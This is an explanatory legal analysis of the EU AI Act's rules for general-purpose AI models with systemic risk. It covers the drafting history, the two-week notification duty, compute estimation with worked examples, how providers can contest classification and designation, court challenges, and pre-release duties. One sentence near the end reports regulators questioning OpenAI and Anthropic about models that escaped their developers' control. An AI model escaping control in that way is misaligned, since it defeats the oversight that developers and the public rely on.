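A later draft, which the software company Algolia copied online as *Article 52b*, extends the duty to the point at which "it becomes known that these requirements will be met". The reason given in the preamble to the final Act is that companies allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before its training is complete.

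The same draft removed reach as a trigger for notification. This fits the earlier timing, whether or not the drafters intended it to, because a model gains business users only after release. The remaining trigger is something a provider can often foresee.

None of these drafts specified a consequence if the Commission did not respond to a notification. The two weeks were always the provider's deadline for notifying the Commission, and no version required the provider to keep the model off the market during that period.

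### The December agreement

The decisive trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours, and that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the pressure for codes of conduct. Key4biz's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) described the agreement's two tiers: transparency duties that all foundation models must meet before placement on the market, and a stricter regime for "high impact" models.

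The Parliament prevailed on the main point, that the law would impose binding duties backed by fines. The final compute threshold of 10^25 operations was also a tenth of the presidency's November figure, so the presumption covers more models. But the three governments also obtained concessions. Codes of practice became the main practical way to show compliance, and the final text allows providers to use their own staff for adversarial testing. It also replaced the Parliament's proposed registration duty with a list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission publishes.

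### Was a licence ever on the table?

No EU institution formally proposed a licence or a waiting period for models. Neither appears in the Commission's proposal, the Council's 2022 position, the Parliament's 2023 position or the presidency's compromise drafts of October and November 2023. Someone may well have suggested one, since members of the Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments in committee and governments made many of their comments in private.

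The legislators took no decision on requiring approval for models, because nobody with the power to formally propose it had done so. They did reject or give up compulsory testing by outsiders and registration by the provider, and they declined to leave models to self-regulation.

### Reasons on the record and reasons supplied later

No one had proposed requiring approval, so the official papers and the Act's preamble contain no argument against it. They do contain reasons for the lighter controls the legislators chose, and some of those reasons would also count against approval.

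The most substantial reason for not requiring approval was limited knowledge. In its October note, the Council of the EU explained that understanding of systemic risks, and of the tools to address them, was "still evolving". The presidency concluded that providers should discuss best practice with one another and draw up a voluntary code. This lack of knowledge would have been an even greater problem for an authority that had to approve or refuse models.

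The Council of the EU's November draft defined models with systemic risk partly as those whose outputs "may not be known and understood" at release. That uncertainty is a good reason to monitor a model in use, but also to hesitate before releasing it, particularly if the release can't be undone. The presidency acted on the first reason by giving the Commission the power to carry out "ex-post evaluations" and to seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall.

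The preamble that Smuha reproduces presents innovation and legal certainty as aims of the whole Act. The legislators wanted to support innovation, let AI products move freely between member states and prevent a patchwork of national rules. Those aims favour common rules but don't settle how strict the rules should be. An EU-wide approval would also let a model move freely. The three governments argued more specifically for certainty when they objected to "un-tested norms". The lack of technical standards also explains why legislators turned to codes of practice, which can be written faster.

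Critics of the three-country paper suggested another motive, protecting European developers. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models at the time, and critics attributed the governments' position to pressure from them. This is a plausible explanation of the paper. In its simple form, though, it does not explain the missing approval step, because the presidency's October note already lacked that step a month before the paper appeared. The governments may have made their views known earlier, but the visible effect of their campaign was on testing and sanctions.

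Time pressure probably mattered as much. The October note contained no legal drafting on models, and the deal followed only about seven weeks later, in December. Kaminski and Selbst's description of the Act's approach to general-purpose AI as an "afterthought" fits this history. An approval scheme would have needed criteria, deadlines, appeals and an authority with enough experts, and the AI Office did not yet exist. A duty to notify the Commission was much quicker to draft.

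### Whether the Digital Omnibus reopened the question

The Commission gave the legislators a chance to revisit the subject when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. By then the AI Office existed and the duties on model providers had begun to apply. But the proposal would mainly simplify the Act and postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note of 17 April, listed the five political questions for the second trilogue:

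- new bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material
- the treatment of AI in products that already have their own safety laws
- the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities
- the time allowed for adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content
- the deadline for national "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI under supervision

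None of these disputes concerned when the Commission should learn of a model, or whether it should have to approve a release. The dispute over the AI Office came closest, but it was about AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in where the Office took no action, while the Council wanted the Office to have sole responsibility. Pisonero Hernandéz reported for Agence Europe that the May 2026 compromise settled this dispute with a list of exceptions for national authorities.

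The final amending regulation changed only one article in the chapter on models, Article 56. It removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. In the November 2023 draft, an approved code would have created that presumption. The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the rules on classification and notification and the providers' main duties. It also kept the start date of the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, although it postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

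## The two-week notification

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1), point (a), which is having high-impact capabilities. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, they must do so "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met".

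### What starts the two weeks

A provider can easily tell when its model has high-impact capabilities under the Act, because the law presumes them once training passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider usually knows earlier that the model will pass this threshold, since companies plan their compute before they start training.

According to *Recital 112*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, early notice helps the AI Office anticipate a release and lets the provider start working with the Office early. The recital describes this as especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, since compliance may be harder to ensure after release. All of these purposes depend on the notice arriving before release, yet Article 52(1) does not mention release.

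The Act also does not specify how certain a company must be before "it becomes known" that a model will meet the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require fairly little certainty. A provider may have to notify before training is complete if it "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. A company therefore can't hold back its notice just because the run might fail. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

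It is also uncertain whether companies must give notice of very capable models trained with less compute than the threshold. Article 52(1) refers to high-impact capabilities, and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the article would require notice from a company whose model used 5×10^24 operations but matched the best models on every benchmark. The European Commission reads it more narrowly. Until it adopts further criteria in a delegated act (a measure by which it amends or supplements parts of a law), it requires notice only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a company makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The recital supports this reading, because it refers to requirements "that lead to the presumption". For now, the Commission will have to find and designate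 a very capable model below the threshold itself.

### Estimating the compute

The European Commission tells providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the "large pre-training run", the main run on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. If the estimate passes 10^25, the provider should notify within two weeks. Otherwise, the provider should keep monitoring actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total reaches the threshold or is going to.

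There are two common ways to make the estimate. A company can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. Or it can work from the design of the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how the parameters should change takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token.

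The total includes more than the main run. As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the company discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
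| Training existing weights that the company builds into the new model | Training a "parent" model that the company uses to teach the new one, known as distillation |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

If a company generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The exception for distillation matters more, because distillation can give a small model much of a large model's ability without requiring as much compute.

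The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin matters mainly near the threshold. If a company estimates 8.0×10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.04×10^25. The Commission tells providers to compare the estimate itself with the threshold, so this company would not have to notify yet, but it should document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

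### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and a description of how the provider reached it, including any approximations. The provider may add arguments that the model does not present systemic risk. Article 52(1) requires information showing that the requirement "has been met". This wording is odd because the notice can precede training, so in practice a forecast must be enough.

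The Commission's list does not include a planned release date, test results or a description of safeguards. The list is not exhaustive, but a provider that follows it could notify the Commission of a powerful model without saying when it plans to release the model or how dangerous the model might be.

Providers notify the Commission but do not apply for its approval. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply, and providers need not wait for a reply. The Commission does encourage informal cooperation with the AI Office during training, partly to "ensure timely market placement".

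One notice may also cover many releases. The Commission considers everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run to be the same model, whether the work happens before or after the model goes on the market. A company that trains one base model and sells four successively better versions of it would apparently have to notify only once.

### Example A: a large run planned in advance

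Suppose a company plans a model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 2.7×10^25

This is well over the threshold, even if the true figure is 30 per cent lower. The company settles the plan on Friday 8 January 2027, starts training on 1 February and intends to release the model in July. It has 10,000 H100 chips. In one of its worked calculations, the European Commission assumes that an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second and averages half that. At this rate the run would take about nine weeks.

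The company knows on 8 January that the model will cross the threshold, so the two-week notification period starts that day. If the period started only when the model crossed the threshold, it would not begin until the fourth week of training.

The last day for the notice depends on two other laws. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to fines. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under its Article 12, time limits in the AI Act start on the working day after the event, which here is Monday 11 January. Article 12 otherwise refers to Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general law on time limits. Under that law, weekends count, but a period that would end on a weekend or public holiday continues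 to the end of the next working day. The company's two weeks therefore end on Monday 25 January.

This special starting rule may not cover notifications. Article 12 refers to time limits under the AI Act in general, but Article 1 of the same regulation limits its scope to evaluations and fining proceedings. Under Regulation 1182/71 alone, the two weeks would end on Friday 22 January. A careful company would use that date. It would also avoid filing at the last minute, because under the new regulation a digital document counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it.

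On either count, the notice is due at least a week before training and more than five months before release. The Act doesn't guarantee that much warning. If the company had settled its plan on Friday 29 January, just before training began, the notice could have come as late as mid-February, after training had started.

### Example B: a model that crosses the threshold days before launch

A second company estimates that its model will take 8.0×10^24 operations. It does not notify the Commission, and it monitors its compute as the Commission asks. The results after pre-training are disappointing, so on Monday 1 March 2027 the company decides to add 3.0×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This would bring the total to 1.1×10^25. With the same chips and efficiency as in example A, the extra training takes about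 a week, and the total passes the threshold on the fifth day. The company plans to launch on Thursday 11 March.

The company is in this position only because it changed its plan. If it had intended the extra training from the start, it should have included that training in its first estimate and would have had to give notice much earlier.

The two-week period starts on 1 March, when the company adopts a plan that will take the model past 10^25. The notification is due by Monday 15 March at the latest, or possibly a day later under the special starting rule. The two-week limit on its own would therefore let the company notify the Commission four days after releasing the model.

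The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and two weeks is the longest it can ever take. Here the company has to report a number and a method, and it had both on 1 March. It could reasonably ask for a few days to check the calculation or to prepare any arguments against classification, since those are submitted with the notice. But it would struggle to explain why it launched the model before notifying the Commission.

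A company could still lawfully notify after release in a narrower case. Suppose the company had never planned to cross the threshold, but discovers on 10 March that it forgot to count some discarded synthetic data and that the model crossed on 5 March. It launches on 11 March as planned and notifies on 12 March. This is probably prompt enough, and it is well within two weeks of the crossing.

The result is less clear if the model had crossed the threshold in January. Article 52(1) counts two weeks from when the model meets the requirement, whether or not the company has noticed. On a strict reading the notice would be late, although the Commission's 30 per cent margin might excuse an honest mistake in the estimate.

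In every version of example B, the company does not have to postpone its launch until it has notified. But the other duties for models with systemic risk, including the duty to assess and reduce those risks, apply as soon as the model meets the condition. For a company whose model crosses the threshold days before launch, assessing and reducing the risks is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the notice.

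### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's compute. If it did, and the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too. The company must then send its own notice within two weeks, with the same kind of information.

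For the model in example A, one third is 9.0×10^24 operations, or about three weeks of work for the 10,000 chips. Few companies would use that much computation to adapt a model. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission likewise expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the test.

A company that doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took should use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP when the original carries systemic risk. This can be much stricter than using the real figure. For example, someone modifying model A without knowing its compute would become a provider after roughly eight days of training on those chips instead of three weeks.

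The one-third test can also leave a gap. Suppose the company in example B releases its model at 8.0×10^24, and a different company does the extra training. If the second company adds 3.0×10^24, or 37.5 per cent of the original compute, it becomes a provider and must notify because the total is over 10^25. If it adds only 2.5×10^24, the total is still over the threshold, at 1.05×10^25, but the second company is not a provider under the test because it added only about 31 per cent of the original compute. The first company never trained a model past the threshold, and it is unclear whether either company has to notify. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the model had changed significantly. It could also designate the model.

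### What happens if a provider does not notify

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, Article 52(1) allows it to designate the model. The Commission says it may also fine the provider. The provider's duties start when the model meets the condition, not when the Commission designates it, so a company cannot delay them by failing to notify. If the Commission designates a model on other criteria, such as its number of users, the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider.

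The European Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. Its procedural rules give it five years to impose a fine, and if a breach continues, that period starts only when the breach ends. A failure to notify probably counts as a continuing breach, in which case a company could not escape a fine by waiting.

A missing notice does not by itself take a model off the market, and without one the Commission has to find out about the model another way. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. Any of these might reveal an unreported training run.

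### The threshold and the notifications since 2025

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). Pressure to do so began before the duty to notify applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to one by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

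The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure since. Its guidelines also appear unchanged, as its website still offered the July 2025 version in late August 2026. A higher threshold would reduce the number of notices, but the Commission would also hear about fewer models before their release.

The European Commission expected the first notices within two weeks of 2 August 2025. They were due from every provider that had trained, was training or planned to train a model with systemic risk and intended to release it after 2 August.

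No public count of notifications has come to light, so it is unclear how many providers submitted one. The European Commission says only that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about systemic risks. On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office must therefore have had some idea of who they were, but it could have learned this from their notices or from its own research.

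## Classification, designation and how a provider can contest them

Notifying the Commission about a model does not settle whether the model is classified as having systemic risk, which brings the extra duties. A provider that disagrees with the classification can ask the Commission to change it, but the procedure depends on how the model received it.

### Three routes to the same status

Only a general-purpose model can count as a model with systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is outside the rules for general-purpose models even if its training took 10^24 operations. Its developer has no classification to contest,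 although the Commission could disagree about how narrow the model is.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two conditions for systemic-risk status, and Article 52 adds a way to deal with providers that failed to give the required notification.

| How the model gets the status | Who decides | When the extra duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| It has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Nobody, because the status is automatic | When the model meets the condition |
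| Its capabilities or impact are equivalent, judged on the criteria in Annex XIII (Article 52(4)) | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | When the Commission informs the provider |
| It met the capability condition, but its provider did not notify (Article 52(1)) | The Commission | When the model met the condition, which may be long before the designation |

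The dates differ because a company can tell from its own records that a model has passed the threshold, but it can't know that the Commission will designate a model below the threshold. The duties for a model above the threshold therefore don't depend on the Commission notifying the company.

The status can also begin later than the duty to notify. The company in example A has to notify in January 2027 and starts training on 1 February, but the extra duties start only when its model passes 10^25 operations, on about 24 February.

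### Designation below the threshold

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and the legislators expected it to miss some models. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists what the Commission must take into account when it considers designating one:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
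- the computation used in training, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

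The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes this as an overall assessment, so a model does not have to meet every criterion. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

In the November 2023 draft, having 10,000 business users triggered notification, but that figure now creates only a presumption about reach. It is unclear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51 suggests that it could, because it refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a widely used model without such capabilities would have a reasonable argument against designation. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied reach for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house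 science service, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

The Commission can designate a model long after its release. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market or other companies start working with it. The recital is one of the few places where the legislators give a positive reason for acting late.

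### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can also act on a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support a "qualified alert", which means 31 experts when all 60 seats are filled.

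According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact point at the provider. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may use its investigative powers, but it does not have to designate the model.

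Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks, although an alert that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status seems the more obvious reason to designate it. This looks like a drafting slip, since the preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*) treats both kinds of suspicion as grounds for an alert that can lead to an investigation. It probably makes little difference, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

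### Contesting classification

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model passes the compute threshold can submit arguments with its notification that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The usual argument is that the presumption is wrong for this model because its capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models.

The provider has to prove this. The European Commission expects it to submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can submit forecasts, for instance from scaling analyses, which use the results of smaller models to predict those of a larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its size, its training data and methods, the tools it is likely to use and how much text it will be able to process at once.

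When a provider contests classification, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a model at 1.1×10^25 has a better chance of avoiding classification than one at 10^26. A model that would have led the field in 2023 may be well behind in 2027 while still exceeding the threshold, so an argument that the Act calls exceptional could become common.

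The Act gives providers no express right to have a model reassessed if it was among the best when they notified but has since fallen far behind. This is because the reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) covers only models that the European Commission designated under Article 52(4). The Commission has softened the rule somewhat. It may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, and its decision on a contest may set conditions for a future reassessment. That helps providers who contested at the start, but it is less clear what it offers those who did not.

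The Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond before rejecting its arguments. The provider can also see the Commission's file, subject to confidentiality, and the final decision must give reasons. The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps.

If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the extra duties continue to apply, as they have since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, or if it learns that they were substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also still designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria.

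Filing arguments does not suspend a provider's duties. If it did, every provider would have a reason to file some, however weak, to postpone those duties until after the launch.

### Why safeguards do not count

The European Commission does not accept safeguards, whether planned or already in place, as grounds for removing a highly capable model's systemic-risk status. This applies even if the provider argues that the model refuses dangerous requests and that filters catch whatever gets through. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The safeguards count towards meeting that duty.

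The Commission's position makes sense. If good safeguards removed the status, they would also remove the legal duty to maintain them, so a provider could win its case and then switch off the filters. Users can also bypass a safeguard without changing the model's capabilities.

The Act seems to allow that a model can have high-impact capabilities yet present no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission's guidelines give no example of such a model, and it is hard to think of a convincing one.

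### Example C: a model just over the threshold

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.2×10^25 operations on the same 10,000 chips as in example A. It settles the plan on 25 March 2027 and notifies the Commission on 5 April. With the notice, it argues that the model will not be among the most advanced. It estimates from smaller trial models that the model will score about 45 per cent on a difficult programming test, on which the leading models score over 90 per cent.

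Training starts on 3 May. The model passes the threshold on 26 May, and the extra duties begin even though the Commission has not answered. In mid-June the company sends the finished model's actual result, 48 per cent.

The company wants to release the model on 1 July, and the Commission still has not answered its arguments. The company may release the model without a decision, but by then it must have done what the Act requires of a model with systemic risk.

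On 12 July the Commission accepts the arguments, and the duties end that day. By then the company has already done the work it hoped to avoid. If the Commission had accepted the arguments before 26 May, the duties would presumably never have started. Filing early is therefore worthwhile, although the company then has only forecasts to offer.

If further training in the autumn raised the score to 85 per cent, the company would have to notify again. If the Commission had instead rejected the arguments on 12 July, the model could have stayed on sale, but the company would have been answerable for any failure to meet its duties since 26 May.

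### How strong the arguments must be

The Commission says it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption" when a provider tries to rebut it. The phrase comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 competition law for the largest online platforms. Article 52 does not contain the word "manifestly".

The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets certain financial thresholds and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can contest this by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification, which is almost the same wording as in Article 52(2) of the AI Act. If the arguments do not manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission may reject them at once. If they do, it may open a market investigation before deciding whether the company is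 a gatekeeper.

In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the EU's General Court considered the first stage. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a challenger to the established platforms. The Court upheld the designation. It accepted the demanding standard that a company's evidence must show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is open to question. It also noted that TikTok had grown very quickly and reached about half the size of Facebook. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

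Companies can meet this standard. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. Five months later, after investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service.

Unlike the DMA, the AI Act has no second stage, so it is unclear how hard its test is to pass. Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls the presumption into question gets an investigation. The Commission's guidelines do not explain whether doing the same is enough for a model provider to succeed. If it is, the AI Act's test is easier to pass than it sounds. If the provider must also prove that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the test is at least as hard as the DMA's.

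A provider could also argue that the Commission is not entitled to add the word "manifestly", because the legislators left it out of the AI Act when they copied most of the DMA's sentence, and the guidelines do not bind the Court. The Commission could reply that the Act already implies a strict standard by allowing such exclusions only "exceptionally", and neither argument is obviously right.

The dispute would matter most in borderline cases. A model that scores half as well as its leading rivals on most tests should pass under either reading. Forecasts are more difficult because a company that notifies before training, as the Act intends, can rarely show anything with great certainty. A strict test applied only to the first notice would favour companies that find out late that they have crossed the threshold. The Commission's willingness to consider later results reduces this problem.

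### Contesting a designation

Article 52(5) applies when the Commission has designated a model on the Annex XIII criteria and the provider believes that circumstances have changed.

| | Contesting classification | Contesting a designation |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those that meet the capability condition, normally by passing 10^25 operations | Those that the Commission designated under Article 52(4) |
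| When | With the notification | Six months after the designation, at the earliest |
| What the provider must show | That the model does not present systemic risk | Objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation |
| What the Commission must do | Accept or reject the arguments | Take the request into account, after which it may reassess the model |
| Trying again | No express right | Six months after the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation |
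| Duties in the meantime | Continue | Continue |

As Article 52(5) is worded, a provider that the Commission designated because it had failed to notify cannot request a reassessment. It might send a late notice with arguments attached, but the Act does not make clear whether the Commission would have to consider them.

### Example D: a designated coding model

Suppose another company has a model that took 6×10^24 operations to train, well below the threshold. The model writes and runs software with little supervision, and 14,000 businesses in the EU use it. The scientific panel issues an alert in February 2027. The Commission hears the company's views, designates the model and informs the company on Monday 3 May.

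The extra duties begin on 3 May, and the company is not in breach for the months before that date. The model has been on the market since 2026 and remains available.

The company thinks the Commission misread the test results. It cannot raise this under Article 52(5), because a mistake in the original decision is not a new reason. It has to go to court by 13 July 2027, almost four months before it may first request a reassessment.

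On 3 November the company requests a reassessment. Most of its customers have moved to newer products, leaving 3,000 business users, and the best models have improved a great deal since May. These are probably the kind of reasons the Act requires. The Commission reassesses the model and decides on 17 January 2028 to keep the designation, so the company can request another reassessment from 17 July. If the Commission had declined to reassess the model, Article 52(5) would not have imposed another six-month wait.

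### Going to court

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it. The company has two months from receiving the decision to file its case, plus ten days that the Court's rules add for distance. In example C, a company that received a rejection on 12 July 2027 would have to file by 22 September.

The Court can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to take it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. On technically complex questions, the judges usually check that the facts are accurate, that the evidence supports the conclusion and that the Commission made no manifest error, rather than replace its assessment with their own. A provider may therefore have a better chance arguing that its hearing was unfair than disputing what a benchmark means.

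A provider cannot challenge an automatic classification directly, because the Commission has taken no decision for the Court to annul. The provider must first present its arguments and receive a rejection. If the Commission never replies, the provider can formally call on it to act under Article 265 of the treaty and, if the Commission has not defined its position within two months, sue it for failing to act.

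The effect of a successful challenge also depends on which decision the Court annuls. If it annuls a designation under Article 52(4), the designation is treated as if it had never existed. If it annuls the Commission's rejection of a provider's arguments, the model is still over the threshold and the presumption still applies. The Commission must then decide again, and could reject the arguments a second time with better reasoning.

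Bringing a case does not suspend the decision. The Court can order a suspension or other interim measures if the company's case appears serious at first sight, if waiting would cause the company serious and irreparable harm, and if its interests outweigh those on the other side. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable, since compensation can usually make it good later. Suspending a rejection would achieve little, because the duties come from the Act itself.

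Earlier cases about platforms are not encouraging for companies that want interim relief. The President of the General Court refused ByteDance's request in February 2024 because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent. Amazon challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and in September 2023 it won a suspension of one duty, to publish a database of the advertisements on its platform. Six months later the Vice-President of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension, holding that the public interest in applying the law on time outweighed Amazon's interests.

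Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost their main cases in 2025, more than two years after their designations. Amazon challenged the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, and the General Court held that the legislators were entitled to choose it. A provider could challenge the AI Act's compute threshold in the same way, but would probably lose too. Zalando argued that many of its users never saw anything from outside sellers, but it could not show how many, so the Court allowed the Commission to count all of them. A provider that contests a presumption without good data of its own risks the same result.

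TikTok, Amazon and Zalando kept operating throughout these disputes, because the question was which duties applied to them. A dispute about a model's status under the AI Act is similar. The provider needs no permission to release its model whether it wins or loses, and the outcome determines whether it must meet the extra duties. By contrast, a drug company that challenges the refusal of a marketing authorisation cannot sell the drug until it has won and the authority has granted the authorisation.

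### Designations, contests and the public list so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, nearly sixteen months after the first notices were due, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced any designation or any decision on a provider's arguments. It may have decided some contests privately, because the Act does not require it to publish those decisions.

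The panel has had little time to issue alerts, since the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an announcement of 25 November 2026, mentions no alert or designation. It describes the panel's contribution to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their developers' control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also links the first test of enforcement to incidents at AI laboratories, and nobody seems to dispute the models' status in those cases.

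Confidentiality may partly explain the missing list. Article 52(6) protects trade secrets, and a list of every notified model would reveal some that companies had not yet announced. This is a weaker reason to omit models already on sale. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the German technology site heise that the Commission would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU.

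Outsiders cannot easily compile the list. Several releases can legally count as one model, and the European Commission accepts that determining whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details. A product launched this year could belong to a model that was on the market before August 2025 and still benefit from the longer deadline for such models.

The Commission depends heavily on what providers tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to check providers' declarations, including compute figures and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on them. The Commission would also rely mainly on these figures and results to decide a provider's challenge.

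## What a provider must do before release without asking permission

A provider may have to wait months for the Commission to answer its arguments about classification, but it can't put off its other work while it waits. The nine duties for model providers in Articles 53, 54 and 55 of the AI Act all matter by the day the model reaches the market, and none requires the provider to apply for permission.

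| Duty | Who has it | What the provider needs on the day of release |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | All providers | A complete file that the AI Office can request |
| Information for downstream providers (Article 53) | All providers | Documents on what the model can do, its limits and how to build on it |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | All providers | A policy already in use |
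| Summary of training content (Article 53) | All providers | A public summary |
| EU representative (Article 54) | Providers outside the EU | A representative in the EU |
| Model evaluation (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Tests, including adversarial ones, and records of them |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | An assessment and working safeguards |
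| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | A way to track and report them |

Open-source providers can be exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. The European Commission does not allow this exemption for models with systemic risk.

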